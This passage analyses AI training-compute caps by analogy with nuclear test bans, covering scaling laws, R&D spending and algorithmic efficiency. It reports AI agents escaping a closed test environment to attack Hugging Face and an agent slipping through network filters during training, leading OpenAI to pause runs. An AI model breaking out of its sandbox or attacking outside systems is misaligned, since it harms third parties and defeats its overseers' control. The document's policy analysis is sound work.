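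An immediate explosive test was unlikely. A presidential directive required the United States to be able to test within 24 to 36 months, and the National Research Council found in 2012 that maintaining this ability took work beyond stockpile stewardship. The laboratories had to preserve a suitable site, special cranes, fast recording equipment and people who knew the old procedures, because a country that relies on substitutes for long enough starts to lose the ability to test. Regulatory approval might take longer than the technical preparations.

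Russian President Vladimir Putin replied on 5 November 2025 that Russia would keep to its CTBT obligations but would respond if the United States or another party carried out a full test. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry was still calling Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*).

No state has openly resumed explosive nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association reported on 9 October 2026 that no government was openly violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In mid-November Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, which monitors compliance with the treaty, still warned that a resumption could have a domino effect, according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026). The United States set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September. The NNSA (2026),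 the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons, said it was meant to improve the detection of secret nuclear tests.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 the United States directly accused China for the first time of breaking its test-ban commitments. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the US claims that China carried out an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China allegedly hid the explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

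American officials later gave the magnitude of the 2020 event as about 2.75. The National Research Council uses this formula for an unmuffled explosion in regions where seismic waves travel well:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 then gives about 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons. Where waves travel poorly, the first number drops to 4.05 and the estimate rises to about 50 tons. The council assumes that decoupling in hard rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so the true yield could have been 400 to 2,000 tons. That range is roughly compatible with the American claim but doesn't confirm it, because the calculation assumes a muffled nuclear explosion, and nobody is known to have tried one in hard rock.

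China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. Its ambassador in Vienna cited a CTBTO statement that the monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement supported China's denial less than it seemed to, because the network can identify only tests of about 500 tonnes or more, as the CTBTO (2026) explained on 17 February. The network had recorded two far smaller events, twelve seconds apart, but the CTBTO couldn't determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

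Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, saw "very little possibility" that the alleged secret Chinese nuclear test was anything but an explosion, as quoted in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim. It found a pattern of waves that can come from either an explosion or an earthquake, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the waves. A Washington research centre found nothing conclusive in satellite images, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

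Inspectors might have settled the matter. The National Research Council thought that inspectors who had free access and knew where to look would probably find evidence of an explosion above 100 tons. But the CTBT allows such inspections only once it is in force. The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime.

If the accusation is true, China broke an important commitment, but its military gain was probably limited. A test below a kiloton might have helped China improve or check its designs, as Liang notes, but would not have given it a new class of strategic weapon.

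### Who would gain from new tests

Experts who spoke to Losey expected American tests to lead other countries to test too, and so to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Ten more tests each would add less than 1 per cent to the American total of 1,054 but 22 per cent to China's 45, and would take Pakistan from six to sixteen. The number of tests is only a crude measure of knowledge, but it is enough to show that the United States has less to learn than its rivals.

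A single American test could still confirm that the laboratories had fixed a serious fault in a warhead, and it would give younger designers experience they lack. But the 2012 committee found no foreign threat from secret testing that would require the United States to test in response.

Russia and China could use full tests to develop strategic weapons beyond their present capabilities. Pakistan and other states that have done few tests would gain the most, including a route to reliable thermonuclear weapons. The National Research Council therefore judged that a general return to full-scale testing would probably create new strategic threats to the United States. A test ban favours the states with the most data from past tests, because the others can't catch up by doing more full-scale tests.

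### How to judge a substitute

Stewardship can replace explosive tests only for certain purposes. Its laboratory experiments reproduce parts of an explosion, and only its computer simulations reproduce the whole. Together, these are enough to maintain a known warhead.

Stewardship can't give laboratories confidence in a design far outside past experience, and preventing such designs is much of the purpose of a test ban. A substitute that could provide that confidence would defeat the ban even if it were expensive.

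Stewardship also took a long time to build. In 2002, ten years after the last American test, the National Research Council's predecessors found it still in its early stages and its prospects uncertain. The confident verdict did not come until 2012. Meanwhile, the United States could rely on a stockpile of tested warheads. A state without one would have had to wait, and a treaty that delays a weapon by twenty years achieves a good deal even if the state eventually builds it.

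How much a substitute for testing undermines a test ban also depends on what earlier data it needs and who has them. Stewardship would threaten the ban much more if governments published their secret test records. Similarly, a way of improving an AI model without a large new training run weakens a training cap most if it is quick, can exceed what existing models do, and starts from material that anyone can obtain.

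## Where a training run falls in the making of an AI model

A nuclear test gives engineers information about a design and destroys the device, whereas a large training run produces the model itself, as a file that anyone who has it can easily copy. A limit on such runs would therefore work more like a limit on production than a limit on testing. It would also not restrict most of the computation developers use for research.

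### From small experiments to release

Developers begin work on a frontier model by training many small models to compare designs and datasets. They throw most of these small models away. They also use existing models to write training material for the new one. By the end of this stage, they have a dataset and know which methods seem to work, but they have not yet trained the frontier model.

Developers then forecast how well a large model would perform, using a scaling law. This is a formula that relates the computation used in training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Developers fit the formula to their small runs and extend it to bigger ones. They use the results to plan the number of weights, the amount of data and the length of the run.

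Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Engineers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during the run, so a usable though weaker model exists well before the run ends.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions, writes programs or carries out tasks on a computer. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

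During evaluation, the developer and sometimes outside testers try the model on difficult or dangerous tasks. They learn more about a model that already exists. Engineers also evaluate checkpoints during training, so training and evaluation overlap.

A company releases a model by giving outsiders access over the internet or by publishing the weights. Its employees usually get the model first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. A model can therefore do useful work inside a company for some time before the public hears of it.

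### The run makes the product

The New Mexico test of July 1945 used up its plutonium core, so the next bomb needed new plutonium. A training run produces a file of the model's weights, which can be copied and reused. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can run many copies at once. Running each copy still costs money because it needs chips, but nobody has to repeat the training.

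A spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas a spy who steals nuclear test data still has to find fissile material and build a weapon. The date of a treaty also matters more for training runs than for nuclear tests. A test ban signed after a country's first test still denies it the results of later tests, which it needs for more advanced weapons, but a training cap signed after a large run leaves the owner free to run as many copies of the resulting model as it has chips for.

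Each large training run also shows developers whether their scaling forecast was right, and they use the lessons in their next model, much as thermonuclear designers learned from one test how to build the next device. But a developer who could forecast a run perfectly would still have to do it to get the weights, whereas a weapons laboratory that could calculate a test's result perfectly would have no technical reason to hold the test.

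### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for weapons. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium in an appendix. If the comparison is right, a training run is closer to enrichment than to a nuclear test, because training and enrichment both use a scarce input to make the essential part of the end product.

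A frontier training run is a chokepoint in several respects. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to particular buyers, officials can measure how much computing power someone has, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips. Uranium enrichment also needs special equipment that few companies make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the AI supply chain is even easier to control. Each of the goods covered by the main nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

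The work of enriching uranium and the work of training a model add up in a similar way. Engineers measure enrichment as a running total of effort, regardless of which centrifuges did it or whether the plant closed for a month. By the time uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, a typical level for power reactors, about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is done. A state with a stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to bomb material than a state with only ore. Likewise, a developer with a base model is much closer to a strong finished model than one starting from random weights.

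The comparison with enriched uranium fails once a model has been trained. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but Sastry and colleagues stress that people can share a trained model without using it up. They also warn that better algorithms and hardware can undermine control over computing power, and that some specialised models might be dangerous despite needing little of it. The minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb of a given design is fairly stable because it depends on physics. No such minimum is known for AI, and the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

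Belfield models institutions for AI on nuclear ones, but says the case for them would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have already improved, so the comparison supports watching and limiting large concentrations of chips more than it supports any fixed FLOP threshold.

### Evaluation as the counterpart of a test

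If training is production, evaluation is probably the stage that most resembles a nuclear test. For example, OpenAI already had its Astra model but needed more than three weeks of further work to establish what the model could do. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level of cybersecurity capability that calls for its strictest precautions. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

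Evaluations also affect what happens next, as nuclear test results do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from a British research centre, describes how developers use evaluations to set the conditions for release and to design safeguards.

A treaty limiting evaluations would be hard to enforce, because they take little computation compared with training and nothing about them is visible from outside. Even if a ban worked, the model would still exist and its owner would understand it less. Nuclear test bans help partly because they leave governments unsure whether new weapons would work, which may lead them not to build the weapons, but a developer who is unsure about a model may well release it.

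Belfield's reason for acting earlier is that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, when someone may already have stolen it or harmed others with it. Governments therefore use the amount of training computation, which is available in advance, as a rough sign of danger. Belfield suggests that companies might first have to notify the government of a large run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval, as they must for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A separate decision on release would follow.

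Company rules have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. A rule that applied only at release would miss risks that emerge during development. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging at that earlier stage.

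### Forecasting a run that nobody may do

A developer under a training cap could still do small runs and forecast the large one. A common form of scaling law is:

loss = floor + a × (C ÷ 10^21)^(−b)

C is the training computation in FLOP. The floor is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because the next word is not always predictable. The developer chooses a, b and the floor to fit the results of the small runs.

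Suppose training runs are capped at 10^23 FLOP, and a developer has done runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Two versions of the formula fit the results about equally well. Version A has a floor of 1.7, with a = 1 and b = 0.155. Version B has a floor of 1.5, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.12. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem.

| Training FLOP | Loss by version A | Loss by version B | Allowed under the cap? |
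|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.70 | 2.70 | Yes |
| 10^22 | 2.40 | 2.41 | Yes |
| 10^23 | 2.19 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 10^24 | 2.04 | 2.02 | No |
| 10^25 | 1.94 | 1.90 | No |
| 10^26 | 1.87 | 1.80 | No |

The versions differ by at most 0.01 on the runs the developer has done, which could easily be chance. At 10^26 FLOP they differ by 0.07, as much as the gain that version A predicts from the final tenfold increase in computation. The developer needs larger runs to find out which version is right, but the cap forbids them. Weapon designers have the same difficulty when two computer models match every recorded test but give different results for an unfamiliar warhead.

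Even an accurate forecast of loss would leave much about a model's abilities uncertain. Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a small fall might come from better spelling of rare names or from a new ability to find security flaws. The forecast also doesn't cover what post-training will add.

A forecast is still useful under a cap because it helps a developer choose between methods. A method whose loss falls faster in small runs is more likely to be better at large scale, though the order can change. The developer can then keep looking for ways to get more from the computation the treaty allows. It can also use the forecast to plan a large run in case the treaty ends or is broken. If it already had the chips and data, it would then need only a few months to produce a large model.

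OpenAI put itself in a similar position for a while in August 2026. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The smaller runs helped it prepare for the large one, but nobody at the company suggested that they could replace it.

### How much computation goes into final runs

The most common mistake in discussions of training is to count only the largest final run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of such a run like this:

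cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip has a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the run achieves a quarter of that peak, and a chip-hour costs $2, then pretraining took about 2.4 million chip-hours and cost just under $5 million. That is a fair estimate for the run, but it leaves out the experiments through which DeepSeek learned how to do it.

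Experiments usually cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent, went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, basic research, unreleased models and the generation of training data.

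Most of the $480 million seems to have gone to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 120 days and $2.10 give a cost of roughly $380 million.

Belfield writes that the most capable systems need a large fraction of a company's computing power while they train. This is compatible with the small share in Epoch AI's estimate. At $2.10 an hour, $5 billion would rent about 270,000 such chips for a year. GPT-4.5 would have used nearly a quarter of them, but only for four months, so its share of the year's spending was about 8 per cent.

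These figures are rough because they rest on documents shown to investors before the end of 2024, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. If the research part was $1 billion instead of the assumed $2 billion, the share of final runs rises to 12 per cent. The estimates also measure money rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If a dollar spent on experiments buys only half as many operations, final runs account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP, which is still a minority.

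Denain and Wu found the same pattern in two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. In periods ending in mid to late 2025, final runs took 22.6 per cent of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. OpenAI may divide its spending differently now than in 2024, because Epoch AI puts the company's 2026 computing commitment at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

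A cap on single runs would leave most of this work legal. It would stop the largest final runs and the training of any unreleased models of the same size, but developers could still run smaller experiments, generate training data, evaluate models and run existing ones. If OpenAI had moved all the money for its 2024 final runs into experiments, its experiment budget would have grown by only about 11 per cent. The chips freed by a cap would therefore add little to the research already under way.

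The division of costs also affects which companies a cap would restrict most. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, skip many experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. The evidence is weak, since MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't. If Denain and Wu are right, a cap would restrict a larger share of followers' work, while the leaders could continue most of their research.

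The best model doesn't always come from the largest run either. OpenAI had usually increased training computation about a hundredfold with each generation of its GPT models. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, so someone watching only for record-breaking runs would have missed GPT-5.

### Runs that stop, resume and branch

Engineers can stop a training run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or continue training from one checkpoint in two different ways. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026 for safety reasons.

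The first halt came after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements were not enough.

On 20 September, an agent practising searches during a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 23 October the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models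 after barring internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. ChatGPT stayed available to the public throughout.

The paused runs could presumably continue from their checkpoints, so OpenAI mainly lost time and some use of its chips. But OpenAI said it would not restart the run in which the agent escaped and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model's behaviour in line, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so the abandoned run and its replacement may well share the same pretrained weights. An inspector could reasonably count them as two runs or as two branches of one long computation.

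OpenAI also treats a run as having decision points along the way. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. Nobody could apply such a rule to a nuclear test, because there is no chance to reconsider after it starts.

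Released models are no easier to count than training runs. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Under a treaty that counted released models, these would count as two, although the expensive part of the training happened once.

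A careless definition of a training run would also make a cap easy to avoid. Suppose each run may use at most 10^25 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, saves the weights, declares the run finished and starts another from them. After three such runs, the model has had 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training, nearly three times the limit, though no single run has exceeded it. A cap on the total computation used to produce a set of weights would prevent this.

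### Necessity, timing and counting

With present methods, a developer needs a great deal of training computation to make a model well beyond all existing ones, and forecasts and evaluations can't replace that training. Large-scale training is therefore more necessary for such a model than an explosive test was for a simple fission bomb. But GPT-5 shows that the next advance doesn't always need a record-breaking run, and only one developer has to do the training if others can get the weights. Developers who want only to match an existing model have cheaper options.

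The training run comes late in a company's work, but before the model exists. When outside pressure stopped South Africa's nuclear test in 1977, the country could still finish its bomb. By contrast, a developer stopped before a large run has only a plan and some small models. A cap imposed before the run therefore prevents more than a test ban does, but if it comes after the run, the developer already has a complete model.

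A single run is a poor unit for counting. The total computation behind a model is a better one, but it isn't obvious what to include. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model's attempts at tasks take computation even before anyone adjusts the weights. Monitoring those attempts for dangerous behaviour takes more, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. If a cap on total computation included monitoring, developers could train their models further by monitoring them less.

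## How fast better algorithms lower the computation a model needs

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so a training cap written in FLOP allows more capable models over time even if everyone obeys it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If it doubles every few months, a cap stays effective for a few years at most, but the cap could last much longer if each doubling takes two or three years. Published estimates cover that whole range. Most of them also come from years when the largest runs grew about fivefold annually, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a cap would end that growth.

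### Effective compute and the halving time

To compare runs from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = C × 2^(t/T)

C is the run's computation in FLOP, and t is the time since the reference date. T is the halving time, which is how long it takes for the computation needed for a given performance to fall by half. If T is 8 months, a run of 10^24 FLOP done 8 months from now should produce as good a model as a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP today.

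One way to estimate T is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. Often only a few models qualify, so the estimate can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival model, and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

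The other way is to fit a scaling law that includes the date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of data count for more as the years pass, and estimated how quickly. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates of improvement add up:

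1/T = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If parameters became twice as useful every 24 months and data every 12 months (invented numbers), T would be 8 months. The fitted value of T was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

This is still the standard historical estimate, but newer models tend to be both bigger and better designed, so it's hard to tell which change improved them. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times lower. The fitted trend also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the models in the dataset show a gain of less than 10,000-fold.

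Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and nobody changes the cap for three years. The historical estimate and the rounded ends of its range give these results:

| Halving time | Gain in 36 months | Effective compute of the largest legal run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2^(36/5) ≈ 147 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2^(36/8) ≈ 23 | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 14 months | 2^(36/14) ≈ 6 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

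DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would break this cap. If the computation needed halves every 8 months, a developer could legally match the model after about 14 months. If it halves every 14 months, that would take two years.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer estimates are faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, then fitted this relationship:

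capability = k × log(computation) + b

The estimate of k, the benefit of more computation, comes from three families of Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. As methods improve, b rises. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

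*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms, including improvements in post-training, reduce the computation a model needs about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate is based on the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. However, the paper's measure of what extra computation achieves comes from only two model families.

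The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks how quickly the computation needed to match a known capability falls. The median decline across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. These figures are a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move, because catching up can be easier than moving ahead. For instance, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

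*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published halving times of 6 to 8 months, but the third is for the cost of running models rather than training them, so its agreement with the other two is not independent confirmation.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave a personal best guess that better algorithms, including post-training, reduce the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months. Three years under the same cap would then multiply effective compute by 1,000, so the largest legal run would match a run of 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. At the ends of Ho's range the multiplier would be 8 or 125,000, which is too wide a range for a government to plan around sensibly.

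Ho also finds the tenfold figure a bit suspicious. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Ho thinks better training data explains part of the gain. The growth of training runs may explain another part, and that possibility matters most for a cap.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

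Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the historical gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Adding all the improvements to an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

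They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continued, the advantage would have been about 77-fold for the larger runs typical of 2017.

An advantage can grow like this without any new invention. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.08) with an old method and as C^(−0.10) with a new one (these exponents are invented). To match an old run of C FLOP, the new method needs computation proportional to C^0.8, so the ratio of old to new computation grows as C^0.2. When the old runs become a hundred times larger, this ratio becomes about 2.5 times larger. If runs grow steadily over the years, a plot of the ratio over time would look like steady algorithmic progress, even though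 neither method had improved.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms produced a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 for runs at the frontier, which they put at about 10^22 FLOP in 2023. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only about 20-fold. Over the eleven years, these gains average 2.1-fold a year at the growing frontier and 1.3-fold a year at the small fixed size. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between parameters and data account for 88 per cent of the frontier gain on a logarithmic scale.

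The study's largest models had 29 million parameters, so its frontier figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The study alone would be a weak basis for a treaty, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and newer methods improved it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that the methods mattered more than these results suggest, because many of them made very large runs possible. Careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything.

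*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the situation under a cap on computation. It uses results from thousands of models released since 2022 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems. On four of six tests, the best expected scores estimated from earlier models also fitted later ones, so newer methods had barely raised what a fixed amount of pretraining could achieve, but in mathematics the best expected score kept rising.

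*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, applies the idea to a proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. It uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study to compare progress since 2017 along the growing frontier with progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. The computation needed halves about every 7 months along the frontier, but about every 13 months at the fixed scale. Over three years, the slower rate gives a 7-fold gain and the frontier rate a 35-fold gain. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer, which developers can adopt only once.

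| Estimate | Size of the runs | Gain per year | Halving time | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3× | 31 months | 2× |
| Patel and Han | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6× | 18 months | 4× |
| Forethought | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 13 months | 7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Growing | 2.1× | 11 months | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Growing | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 20× |
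| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Growing | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 43× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Growing | 6× | 4.6 months | 220× |
| Epoch AI | Growing | 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

The rates in the lower half of this table include gains that developers got by making runs bigger, which a cap forbids. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to apply them to a world that has banned large runs.

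The top rows are also an unreliable guide, because they come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap and leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably in the year before its estimate without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if efficiency at a fixed size barely improves. A tenfold gain in three years seems a reasonable planning figure for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a hundredfold gain wouldn't be astonishing.

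### Why efficiency helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of algorithmic progress. More developers can afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. At the same time, every developer, including the richest, can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

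Suppose efficiency triples every year and a follower has a hundredth of the leader's computation. After 4.2 years the follower can train the model the leader has today. By then the leader can use the same methods with a hundred times the computation, so it is still ahead. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the companies with the most computation and reach others later.

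The leader's advantage may be larger than this, because leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If methods work better at large scale, the leader also gains more than others do from methods that everyone knows.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to training computation. Efficiency mattered much more for weaker models. Among the major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on one test fell 50-fold. The researchers assume that a better technique helps equally in training runs of every size, so they may attribute to computation some gains from techniques that work best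 in large runs. Their method also requires the size of each run, which leading companies seldom publish.

Pilz and colleagues observe that followers catch up when leaders reach a ceiling beyond which extra performance is impossible or useless. A training cap would limit computation rather than performance. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, any company with about $1.5 million to spend could use as much computation on a training run as the leader, at the chip prices and speeds used earlier for DeepSeek-V3. The leader would keep its secret methods and existing models but lose its advantage in computation, which Mertens and colleagues found to be the most important advantage at the frontier.

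Algorithms would continue to improve and spread under a cap on training computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as requirements fall, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable. Proposals for a cap therefore often include lowering it over time or restricting research.

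### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a limit on computation could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. A method that works very well in large runs may look ordinary in small ones, so researchers could overlook it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations do the opposite, looking good at small scale but not at large scale.

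*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the computation used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the computation for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they perform the same arithmetic more efficiently. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a single run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP uses as much computation as 25,000 such projects. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations even if each project had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2.

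These totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each idea and later checks in bigger models. They also come only from companies that publish their methods. But researchers with less computation would probably waste less of it. The computation needed is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year for innovations that require real training. If that continued, the typical project would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A limit on each project's total computation might then slow research noticeably.

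A cap on single runs is much looser. At $1.5 million a run, the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computation in 2024 would pay for more than 3,000 runs at 10^24 FLOP. Researchers could test each promising idea many times at the largest size the cap allows. They would still miss methods that help only in larger runs, but those methods are no use to anyone who obeys the cap. The missed methods would matter if the treaty collapsed and developers had both the chips and a reason to try larger runs.

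Unlike a weapon designer under a test ban, an AI developer under a computation cap can train and evaluate the exact model it intends to use. The large-experiment argument, though a good reason to expect slower progress above the cap, is therefore a much weaker reason to expect it below. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that models would keep improving through advances that work at any scale, even if the world's supply of computation suddenly stopped growing.

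### Can researchers make up for missing computation?

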